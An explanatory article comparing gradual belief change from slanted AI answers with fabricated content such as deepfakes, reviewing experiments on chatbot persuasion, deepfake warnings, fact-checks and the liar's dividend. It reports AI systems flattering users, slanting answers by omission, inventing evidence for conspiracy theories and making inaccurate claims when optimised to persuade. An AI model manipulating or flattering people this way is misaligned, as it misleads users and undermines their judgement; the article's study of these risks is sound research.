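# Gradual Persuasion by AI Systems Compared with Fabricated Content

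## What is being compared, and the argument in four steps

Gradual persuasion by AI systems is a slow change in a person's beliefs caused by many ordinary exchanges with a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Fabricated content is false material that someone passes off as real, such as a video of a speech that nobody gave. Some writers on AI and society think gradual persuasion deserves more concern than fabricated content because it is harder to notice, prove and correct.

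Two hypothetical cases show the contrast. In the first, a fabricated video of a candidate admitting to taking a bribe appears three days before an election. The video may do its damage quickly, but it is a single object that a journalist can trace, the candidate can deny, a platform can label and a court can later examine.

In the other, a tenant asks an AI assistant about rent control every week or so for a year. Every answer is accurate. The assistant tends to start with the harm to housing supply and mention the benefits for sitting tenants late, and the studies it cites lean the same way. An economist would call any single answer a defensible summary. By the end of the year, the tenant has moved from mildly supporting rent control to mildly opposing it, and she believes, perhaps rightly, that she read up on the subject and changed her mind.

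### Fabrication, persuasion, manipulation and slant

The video is a fabricated item, meaning a single piece of false content, such as a fake video, image, quotation or news story, that someone presents as real. Persuasion is a much wider term for changing what someone believes or prefers by communicating with them, including by giving reasons they can inspect. People often ask for it, for example from a tutor or a doctor.

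*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper largely from Google DeepMind, divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. It does not always require a false belief, since someone can also manipulate a person by playing on their guilt. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the two are hard to separate in practice, as when a fitness coach cites the proven health benefits of exercise while also shaming the client's body.

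The tenant's assistant falls between the two. Its answers are slanted, meaning that what it selects, stresses or leaves out consistently favors one side, even if every statement is true. Each answer on its own passes the test for rational persuasion. Whether the whole year of answers amounts to manipulation depends on whether steady omission counts as misrepresenting information, and a definition written for single outputs does not settle that. El-Sayed and colleagues note that rational persuasion can cause harm when the listener lacks an important fact, as when good arguments convince someone to cook a child a nutritious meal that contains an allergen. Slant repeatedly leaves the listener without such facts, and the omissions favor the same side each time.

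The tenant underwent a gradual shift, which is a change in a person's beliefs made up of many small changes, none of which stands out alone. Slant is a property of a system's answers, so finding it does not establish that anyone who read those answers underwent a gradual shift.

### How researchers measure a change in attitude

Researchers usually ask people how far they agree with a statement, such as "the city should cap rents", on a scale from 0 to 100. They randomly assign some participants to talk with a chatbot about the policy and the rest to a comparison group. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards. Random assignment matters because people who choose to discuss rent control with a chatbot already differ from people who don't, and because opinions also drift with the news. The study measures the whole influence of the conversation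 if the comparison group chats about an unrelated subject, but only what conversation adds to text if that group reads a leaflet arguing the same case.

Suppose average agreement is 54 in the chatbot group and 50 in the comparison group. Many studies would report an effect of four percentage points, but that phrase also describes a different quantity, the change in the share of people who hold a view, such as a rise in support from 48% to 52% of voters. A four-point rise in average agreement could come from everyone moving four points or from one person in ten moving forty, and it need not change anyone's vote.

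To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely attitudes vary. If the SD is 25 points, a four-point effect is 0.16 SD. On a seven-point scale with an SD of 1.5, 0.16 SD would be about a quarter of a point. To find out whether an effect lasts, researchers ask the same people again later. Retention is the share of the immediate effect that is still present, so if the four-point gap has shrunk to one point after a month, retention is 25%.

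Detecting small effects requires very large studies. With an SD of 25 points and the conventional standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm), a simple comparison needs roughly 600 people in each group to detect a shift of four points. It needs nearly 10,000 to detect one point and about 245,000 to detect a fifth of a point, because halving the effect quadruples the number of people required. Asking everyone's opinion beforehand lowers these figures, but they still rise steeply as the effect shrinks. An ordinary experiment on one exchange therefore has little chance of detecting the small steps that may make up a gradual shift. Researchers have to measure the total shift after many exchanges, or study larger steps and reason from those.

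### Who has made the argument

An early version of the argument appears in *Risks from AI persuasion*, a forum essay from the period of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Much of the essay is sceptical. Political canvassing seems to have small effects if any, only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017, and evolution should have left people with some defence against quick manipulation by strangers. Its case for concern is that friends and partners probably influence people far more than advertisements do, because they spend so many hours with them, and an AI companion or assistant could have those hours too. In one scenario, similar to the tenant's, an assistant proves reliable on everyday matters that the user can check, so she comes to trust it on matters she can't, and lets it filter her news. The essay gives a 30% chance that such an assistant would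 become possible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, though it calls the numbers "very made-up". It estimates that the persuasion problem is perhaps ten times smaller than the standard worry about AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

Audrey Tang, who was Taiwan's digital minister during the January 2024 election, has directly ranked persuasive AI against deepfakes, which are realistic fake video or audio made with AI. In an undated remark, Tang cautioned that it was early to say but placed over-reliance on persuasive AI "slightly higher in priority" than deepfakes. Tang reasoned that people can guard against deepfakes if they know they are circulating, but that a candidate's charming virtual persona that talks to a voter all day is hard to distinguish from normal campaigning. Elsewhere, Tang said that disinformation aimed at a mass audience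 has to go viral, which exposes it, while persuasion tailored to one person does not need to. In a 2024 interview for the podcast Your Undivided Attention, Tang similarly described attacks that need no "share" button, but also suggested that advance warnings, which Taiwan had used against deepfakes, would make people wary of one-to-one persuasion too. If so, the two threats differ less than the ranking implies.

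Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, examine ordinary answers to factual questions. They define "careless speech" as a model's answer to such a question that a reader would reasonably take as authoritative and that has at least one defect from a list. Some defects are plain errors or invented references. Others come close to slant, such as relying on one school of thought when several exist, leaving out context, or not signaling uncertainty. The three think the greatest risk to knowledge comes from subtle inaccuracies and biased answers delivered confidently, rather than from obvious hallucinations (a model's outright inventions). In response, they propose a legal duty on providers.

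The accumulation they describe happens mostly outside any one user's mind. Models favour statements that are frequent in their training data, so majority accounts crowd out minority ones, and later models then learn from a web that contains the earlier models' output. A 0-to-100 attitude scale would not capture most of this. The argument is conceptual, and they describe the harms as hard to measure. Careless speech also includes false content presented as real, though nobody set out to make it, so it does not belong wholly on the gradual side of the comparison. In one of their examples, Microsoft's Bing chatbot invented a scandal to explain an indictment of Boris Johnson that never took place, and included a link to a real *Financial Times* article.

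The most general version of the argument covers several kinds of slow harm, from changed beliefs to lost privacy. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) define accumulative risk as risk that develops through the repetition, ordering, persistence or feedback of people's exchanges with AI. They argue, in what they call the "Trajectory Neglect Thesis", that safety work focused on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents will underestimate harms that depend on a history of use. They imagine a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the assistant may keep validating the same account until the person finds alternatives harder to consider.

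Li and colleagues give three reasons why such harms escape attention. First, a dangerous answer can be copied and inspected, but a user who slowly becomes less willing to hear other views may leave no comparable trace. Second, the cause is hard to assign, because users bring their own beliefs and troubles to the conversation, and these shape both what they ask and how they change. Third, measuring the harm requires choosing an outcome, a baseline and a duration, which a test of single answers avoids. They use their comparison with social media to suggest what researchers should investigate, and they treat the idea that chatbots tighten the loop between observing a user and influencing her as a hypothesis. They also decline to rank accumulative harms above catastrophic ones. They are right that a harm's low visibility does not establish that it is insignificant, though it does not establish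 that the harm is highly significant either.

### Deliberate influence and unintended slant

These writers do not all blame the same source. Tang worries about campaigns and hostile states. A developer could also instruct its assistant to favour a policy, or an advertiser could pay for it to favour a product; *Risks from AI persuasion* puts digital advertising at hundreds of billions of dollars a year and propaganda at perhaps tens of billions. The influence can also be unintended. According to the same essay, a model trained on customers' approval will tend to tell people what they want to hear and reinforce what they already believe. The majority bias that Wachter and colleagues describe is also unintended.

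Some definitions of manipulation require an intention to influence covertly. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative outputs by their likely effect on the person, so an unplanned tilt in an AI's answers can count as manipulation. Intention still matters in practice, because investigators can look for the instructions, contracts and knowing employees behind a deliberate scheme even when the answers show no sign of it.

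The direction of the influence can also differ. A sponsor's tilt pushes every user the same way, and a bias in the training data may do the same. Flattery pushes each user further towards the side they already favoured. Supporters and opponents of rent control could both grow firmer in their views over a year while the average attitude stayed the same, and an experiment that reported only the average would find no persuasive effect.

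### The four premises and the missing comparison

Put together from these versions, the argument runs as follows.

1. Conversations with language models change what people believe.
2. Small changes of this kind last, and they add up.
3. Neither the person nor an outside checker sees them.
4. Nobody can contest what nobody has seen.

From these, its proponents conclude that gradual persuasion is a larger concern than fabricated items.

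The first premise covers open persuasion, where the AI visibly argues for a position, and hidden persuasion, where its influence is part of an ordinary task, such as answering a question or completing a sentence, without visible advocacy. The tenant's case is an example of hidden persuasion, so evidence that chatbots win arguments supports it only indirectly.

Much of the argument depends on the second premise. If each of fifty weekly conversations moves the tenant by a fifth of a point and nothing fades, she ends the year ten points from where she started, but if each shift wears off before the next conversation, she is never more than a fifth of a point away. However, *Risks from AI persuasion* points out that a persuader does not need permanent change if people trust it above other sources and come back before the effect wears off.

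The third premise claims both that the user does not notice the tilt and that nobody else detects it. The first claim can be true when the second is false. Even if a user notices nothing, a company that holds the logs, or a researcher who puts the same questions to the system thousands of times, may find the tilt in an audit, a systematic check of a system's behaviour or effects. El-Sayed and colleagues give reasons to doubt that this happens often, because long conversations allow persuasion in small and sometimes unnoticeable steps, and humans do not review the vast number of exchanges.

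Premise four is false if taken strictly, though it sounds obvious. A general warning can protect people who never identify an instance of the influence, and Tang expects warnings about one-to-one persuasion to work this way. Critics can also challenge a system's slant without proving that it changed any particular person's views.

Even if all four premises hold, they show only that some influence goes uncontested. The conclusion also depends on how large the effects are. Suppose a fake video moves 100,000 people by five points and corrections later undo 80% of that, leaving one point per person. A slant that moves ten million people by a tenth of a point, and is never corrected, leaves ten times as much total change. If the slant moves them by a hundredth of a point, the totals are equal. The premises don't establish which figure is nearer the truth. A simple total also ignores timing, which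 matters a lot when a video appears three days before a vote, and it counts every shift as harm, although the tenant may have moved towards the better-supported view.

The writers who advance the argument do not make this comparison. *Risks from AI persuasion* compares persuasion with misaligned AI, Wachter and colleagues compare subtle errors with obvious ones, and Li and colleagues compare slow harms with catastrophes and single bad outputs. Only Tang ranks persuasive AI against deepfakes, and Tang's stated reason is that deepfakes are easier to defend against. That reason does not establish how much harm either one does.

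## How fabricated items are caught, and when correction fails

In March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a video appeared online that seemed to show President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender. The fake was crude and probably fooled few people, and Zelensky dismissed it as a "childish provocation". In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) call it a near miss and ask what effect a better forgery would have had.

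Several things made the video easy to contest. Anyone could inspect the file, and evidence of its origin might exist. Zelensky had either made that speech or he hadn't. He had a strong motive to deny it and, as president, could publish a correction that millions of people would see. The tenant's year of answers about rent control is much harder to contest, since no statement in it is false and it misquotes nobody who might object. But many fabrications also lack some of these features, and a weakness at any step of detection or correction can leave one uncorrected.

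### Finding the fake and tracing it

Fabricated items are sometimes hard to access. *Beyond the deepfake hype*, a commentary on Slovakia's 2023 election, highlights the growing use of encrypted messaging apps in influence operations. A file shared in private groups may reach many voters before any journalist sees it.

People rarely recognise a good fake by eye. Hedrih (2024), in *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings*, describes a British experiment in which 21.6% of participants picked the manipulated clip out of five videos, when guessing would have given 20%. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a 2025 review, cites similar results and adds that people overrate their ability to spot fakes.

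Whether people recognise a fake depends on its content as well as its quality. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, asked Americans in 2020 to sort real news clips from fakes. Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that 89% recognised a fake in which Donald Trump resigned before the election, but only 21% recognised one in which Hillary Clinton made an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan. Lucas takes this as mildly good news, because the more scandalous a fake is, the fewer people believe it. However, a mild fake also gives its target less reason to deny it, so a series of small, plausible fabrications could go unchallenged for much the same reason as slant does.

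*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests of chatbots that Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, ran between February and August 2026, with a follow-up in October. The chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

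Good evidence of a file's origin, such as a label from its maker, a record of its history or the original footage, would make it unnecessary to inspect the pixels for signs of fabrication. The European Union's AI Act requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it, but makers who want to deceive have a strong reason not to. Even campaigns that sign their ads often omit the label. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found more than 220 ads with AI-generated material in the 2026 US midterm cycle, most without a disclosure to voters, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026), an article in a partisan outlet. Not all of these ads are fabricated items, since AI-generated footage does not always attribute false words to someone.

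The company that runs the AI software may have better evidence. In October 2026, as Ahmed recounts, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives trying to place almost 100 fabricated news stories in small and medium-sized news outlets under the names of seven invented reporters. The operatives had used ChatGPT to create the reporters and write the stories, so OpenAI could see their activity. If they had run a downloadable model on their own computers, no company would have had those records. Some legitimate outlets had already published the stories by the time OpenAI intervened.

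### Whether fake video deceives more than false text

Barari and colleagues also tested whether video is an unusually powerful way to lie. In autumn 2020 they showed a representative sample of 5,724 Americans a mock Facebook feed. Some participants' feeds included an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, a former candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, as a deepfake video, an audio clip or text. Washington University in St. Louis reports that the video deceived 42% of its viewers, the audio 44% and the text 42%. The video lowered people's opinion of Warren, but not significantly more than the audio, the text or an ordinary attack ad did.

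*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025), a study of 2,085 participants, found that fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal damaged an innocent politician's reputation and made participants less likely to say they would vote for him. Text-only fakes did not have these effects. Videos faked with conventional editing did as much damage as those made with AI.

*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) tested 443 people on political deepfakes that a first-year student had made quickly with easily available online tools. In some cases the videos cut reported voting intention by up to 20%, but they did not consistently outperform plain text. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* reports a clearer difference between fakes and text: 6% of participants falsely remembered the event after reading about it, 14% after a homemade audio or video fake,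 and 25% after a fake made with a paid service. Barari and colleagues had industry partners and a professional actor, but their videos are now six years old. The case that video is no worse than text was sound for 2020 technology but is less secure now.

### What warnings and fact-checks undo

Clark and Lewandowsky tested whether labelling a deepfake is enough to stop it from influencing viewers. In two of their three experiments, Americans watched a one-minute clip in which John Carter, a fictional local official, seemed to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Some viewers of the deepfake version first read a warning that it was fake. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 labelled "impossible to say".

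In the larger experiment, with 275 people, viewers of the fake averaged 2.14 without the warning and 0.62 with it. A comparison group, for whom slot-machine noise drowned out the confession, averaged −0.29. The warning therefore removed about three-fifths of the fake's effect, though this estimate is rough because each group had only 34 to 48 people. Of the warned viewers, 47% still judged Carter guilty because of the video.

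This happened even among viewers who believed the warning. In the experiment with 175 people, 52 of the 75 warned viewers agreed that the video was a deepfake, but more than half of those 52 still relied on it. A third experiment, with 223 British participants, had similar results using a video in which a vegan influencer seemed to confess to eating meat. Among viewers who got no warning, 88% believed the confession because of the video, compared with 56% of those who were warned.

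But Carter is fictional, so viewers' answers could not be checked against any fact. Someone who knows that a clip is fake may still treat it as a clue to the experimenters' story, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found the same partial effect in a much larger sample of 1,250 people in Britain, using a deepfake witness who accused a politician of a hit-and-run. This resolves the concern about sample size, but the concern about using a fictional case remains because theirs was fictional too.

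These experiments give some support to Tang's hope that general warnings can protect people, but such warnings can also make people discount genuine evidence. In Clark and Lewandowsky's larger experiment, a general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered the guilt rating for the fake confession from 2.14 to 0.73, nearly as much as the specific warning did. It also lowered the rating for a genuine version of the confession from 2.18 to 1.49. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against using general warnings at all.

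Fact-checks shown after a fake have a mixed record. In Dan's experiment, a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage and sometimes eliminated it. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports a less encouraging study of more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues showed them either genuine speeches or fakes in which Nancy Pelosi sympathised with the Capitol rioters and a moderate Dutch politician attacked immigrants. Most viewers doubted the fakes but thought less of the politicians anyway. A fact-check increased viewers' doubts but did not improve their opinions of the politicians. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week.

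All these experiments showed the warning or correction to everyone in the relevant group, so they measure its effect on people who see it. Outside an experiment, many people who see a fake never see the correction. If a fact-check undoes all the damage among its readers, but only a third of the fake's audience reads it, two-thirds of the damage remains.

### Real footage dismissed as fake

A denial helps expose a fake only while people have some reason to trust denials. Politicians can also deny things that really happened, and the legal scholars Chesney and Citron called the benefit of doing so the "liar's dividend". *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) gives the example of Jim Fouts, an American mayor who called recordings of his derogatory remarks "phony, engineered tapes" although experts had confirmed them. In Gabon, an allegation that a video of the president looking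 healthy was a deepfake helped set off a failed coup.

Schiff and colleagues showed more than 15,000 Americans reports of real political scandals, in some cases followed by a false claim from the politician that the story was fake. When the report was in writing, the false claim raised support for the politician more than saying nothing did, by 0.17 SD if he complained that nobody can tell what is true any more and by 0.21 SD if he blamed his opponents. When people watched the scandal on video, only one of four tests showed a gain.

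That is reassuring, but the experiments ran in 2021 and 2022, before most people had seen a convincing AI video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, ran a later test in early 2024 with 182 people in Germany, who watched genuine clips of American state politicians slurring their words. Participants who then read a false claim that the video was a deepfake rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 out of 7, against 3.0 for those who read an apology. They were also more inclined to think the footage was manipulated. But an apology admits the offence, so this comparison favours the false claim. By the study's figures, doubt about the video accounted for only about a sixth of the gap in ratings.

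People can also dismiss real footage without a politician prompting them to. In the 2020 experiment by Barari and colleagues, half of Republicans believed that a genuine leaked clip of Barack Obama was authentic, compared with 20% of Democrats. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts now fear this kind of doubt as well as the fakes themselves. Fabrications cause this harm collectively, and correcting any one of them does not repair it.

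### Harm in recent elections

Slovakia's 2023 election is the best-known case in which a fake may have swung the result. An AI-generated recording that seemed to show election fraud circulated days before the vote, and a pro-Russian politician won. *Beyond the deepfake hype* disputes this simple explanation and points to other factors that had already made Slovak voters susceptible to pro-Russian disinformation.

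Broader counts have so far found less damage than people feared. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) reports that most deepfakes came from obscure accounts and reached small audiences, though the rare, highly realistic ones drew more engagement than most political categories. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, found that deceptive deepfakes were only a fraction of the political ones they collected. These counts cover posts and incidents, so they can show that a fake had few viewers but not how it affected them. They also predate the US midterms of November 2026. Before those elections, Bonn (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Political Ads*, described AI-made advertising as surging.

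### False claims inside a conversation

Fabrications of this kind are public or can become public, but a chatbot can also tell a falsehood to one person in private. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults to test how well such falsehoods persuade people and whether anyone can undo the effect.

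Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned them to chat with a model that argued either for the theory or against it. The chats typically lasted five to ten minutes. The researchers allowed the model to invent evidence except where they told it to be accurate. An automated fact-checker scored the models' claims and rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

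| Model | Belief after it argued for the theory | Belief after it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

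These figures compare belief before and after the chat, because no group went without persuasion. They show little sign that truth has an advantage on average, although large shifts were more common towards the truth. With the unguarded GPT-4o, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from the theory, and 7% moved that far towards it. Participants rated the model as about equally unbiased whichever side it took. Costello and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, which mostly did not follow the instruction to mislead and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points instead of rising.

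Everyone who had heard the case for a theory was then told that the AI might have used false information. They next talked privately with a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the whole transcript and rebutted each false claim. Among people who had first talked to the unguarded model, belief fell by 19.2 points within minutes and ended 5.8 points below its original level. Among those who had first talked to the standard model, it ended 3.2 points below.

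The instruction to be accurate weakened the false case by roughly two-thirds and left the true case about as strong as before. The false case weakened partly because, in 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it did not do so and often ended up arguing against it while laying out the facts. When the model did promote the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect.

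That remainder matters for the comparison with slant because the model was misleading people with mostly true statements, stressing suggestive facts and leaving out context. Costello and colleagues point out that fact-checkers cannot flag a technically accurate claim. The successful correction addressed a list of falsehoods, and this kind of chat contains far fewer of them.

### Whether the correction comes in time

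The correction in these experiments came at once, reached everyone, and came from a corrector who had the full conversation, including the persuader's secret instructions. Real corrections seldom have these advantages. When a chatbot misleads someone at home, that person has to suspect something first, or someone else has to have the log and check it. In the fourth experiment, arguments for a conspiracy theory produced no clear increase in people's willingness to post in its favour, which suggests that others may not hear of the false belief either. This limits the spread of the falsehood, but it also means that fewer friends can object.

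Timing can also determine how much harm a public fake does. Hameleers and his colleagues found that the reputational damage had mostly faded within a week, so a politician two years from an election could wait it out. The candidate in the bribe video has three days until the election, and many people may vote before even a prompt denial reaches them.

An explicit falsehood, whether in a video or a chat, gives critics a specific claim to refute, which slant lacks. Fabricated items are therefore easier to contest in principle, but a fake can still mislead people who see the correction late or never. With slant, the tenant has a year to find a second source that could give her the arguments her assistant plays down, but she couldn't tell from any single answer that she should look for one.

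## How far one persuasive conversation moves people

Most experiments on the first premise, that conversations with language models change what people believe, use open persuasion. They are only indirectly relevant to the tenant's case, but they measure how much a few minutes of text can change someone's beliefs and give some idea why.

### Nearly 77,000 people and 707 issues

The largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 models, and rated it again. The researchers instructed the model to move them towards a set position on one of 707 issues, using one of eight strategies. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop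 after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average chat lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, and those who initially disagreed moved by 15.2. Part of the effect remained a month later.

Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, two OpenAI models. The messages alone moved people by six to seven points. Conversation added 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4.5, which Hackenburg and colleagues report as advantages of 41% and 52%. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Their study was smaller, and a smaller study can easily miss a gap of three points. If the standard deviation is 25 points, a simple comparison needs about 1,100 people in each group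 to detect it.

### Size, training, instructions and personal details

Hackenburg and colleagues also studied what makes some models more persuasive than others. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in training computation. Among commercial models, though, size predicted persuasiveness poorly. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5, which is probably much larger, moved them by 10.5. The March version also beat an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, presumably the same size, by 3.5 points.

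The two versions of GPT-4o differed in their post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. The researchers also tested their own post-training methods. In one, they trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more draft replies would be most persuasive, and the chatbot sent that reply. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of freely downloadable models, but only 0.6 points to the 9.8-point effect of commercial models. Training models to imitate successful conversations produced no clear gain. With the reply-selecting model, a small Llama model was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. People can run models of that size on a laptop, so a commercial developer's safeguards would not stop a determined campaign.

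Instructions mattered about as much. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that human campaigners regard highly did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. These included moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

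Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average and never more than one. But the models received only the person's starting opinion, a short explanation of it, and, in some versions, nine demographic and political details. An assistant that someone has used every day for a year could have far more information about them, and this experiment did not test how much more persuasive that would make it.

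### Why more claims persuade, and how many are true

The most persuasive settings produced more fact-checkable claims, meaning statements specific enough to verify. The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use information, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. Across the eight strategies, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all their conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

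They assigned the instructions at random, but not the number of claims. A model that offers more facts may also write more or sound more expert, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the claims themselves. In a later study, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave the same information instruction to four models and found no overall benefit. The instruction made little difference to three of them, and it cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17 percentage points to 13.

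More claims also meant more errors. An automated check, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims accurate. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, accuracy was 62% when it was told to concentrate on information and 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model with every setting chosen for persuasion would move people by 15.9 points on average and opponents by 26.1, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. David Rand, a senior author, said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a model that runs out of accurate evidence has to start "grasping at straws".

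The errors may be a by-product of the persuasion rather than its cause. When the researchers told one Llama model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, they also found no evidence that inaccurate claims increased persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims.

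The subject matter probably explains why this result differs from the conspiracy experiments of Costello and colleagues, in which an instruction to be accurate removed about two-thirds of the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory. There are plenty of true points to make on either side of a debate about hospital funding or immigration, but few to make for a false conspiracy theory.

Outside researchers interpreted these results differently. Ethan Porter, a political scientist at George Washington University, told Scientific American that they refute the gloomy view that people reject facts that clash with their beliefs. The philosopher Adina Roskies found that encouraging too, but added that people respond to "apparent facts, regardless of their accuracy". In *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, a Cornell University article (Waldron, 2026), Rand added that arguments built entirely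 on accurate claims can still mislead by omission. If a steady supply of checkable claims persuades people, a slanted assistant could persuade them without saying anything false.

### Candidates in three national elections

People may hold loose opinions on many of those 707 issues, but their opinions of presidential candidates are firmer. Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues tested these in a study that *Nature* published in December 2025. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that in the American experiment, 2,306 citizens said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked to a model randomly assigned to support one of the candidates. The model was instructed to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and participants knew it would try to persuade them.

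Waldron reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect of advertisements that researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada, with 1,530 people, and Poland, with 2,118, moved opposition voters by about ten points. The biggest shift came among some 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a state ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. One explanation is that new facts can move people more when they know less about a subject, and most Americans in late 2024 already knew a lot about Trump.

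This study also supports the information-based explanation. When the researchers stopped the model from using facts, it became far less persuasive. The models' claims were mostly accurate, but models supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a *Nature* referee noted that someone who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded very little, and asked how many people had crossed the midpoint of the scale. The comparison with advertising also needs care, because the advertising results came from different experiments with different participants.

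Chen and colleagues avoided that second problem by testing a campaign video and chatbots side by side. In August 2025 they assigned Americans to watch an unrelated video, watch a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, or talk with a chatbot. The campaign video and the chatbots both argued that immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Compared with the unrelated video, the campaign video raised the share of people who supported the policy (not their average level of agreement) by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. On a second issue, the minimum wage, a technical fault blanked out the campaign video, so Chen and colleagues used an estimate from an earlier experiment instead. The chatbots again had the larger effect, at 13.6 percentage points compared with 5.9 for the video.

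However, the chatbots had more time to persuade people. A typical conversation contained more than 600 words from the model, far more than anyone can say in a minute. The result shows that a chat persuades people more than an advert does, which is the practical question for a campaign. It doesn't show whether a person with as much room to argue would have been as persuasive.

### Debaters and canvassers

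*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal before and after a text chat with either a person or a recent AI model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The researchers did not tell them which. The models were instructed to persuade by providing information. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

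The best human persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000, and the debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how they did relative to the AI. The debaters chose the issues, and all 56 of them had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Points moved | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
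| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, studying the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

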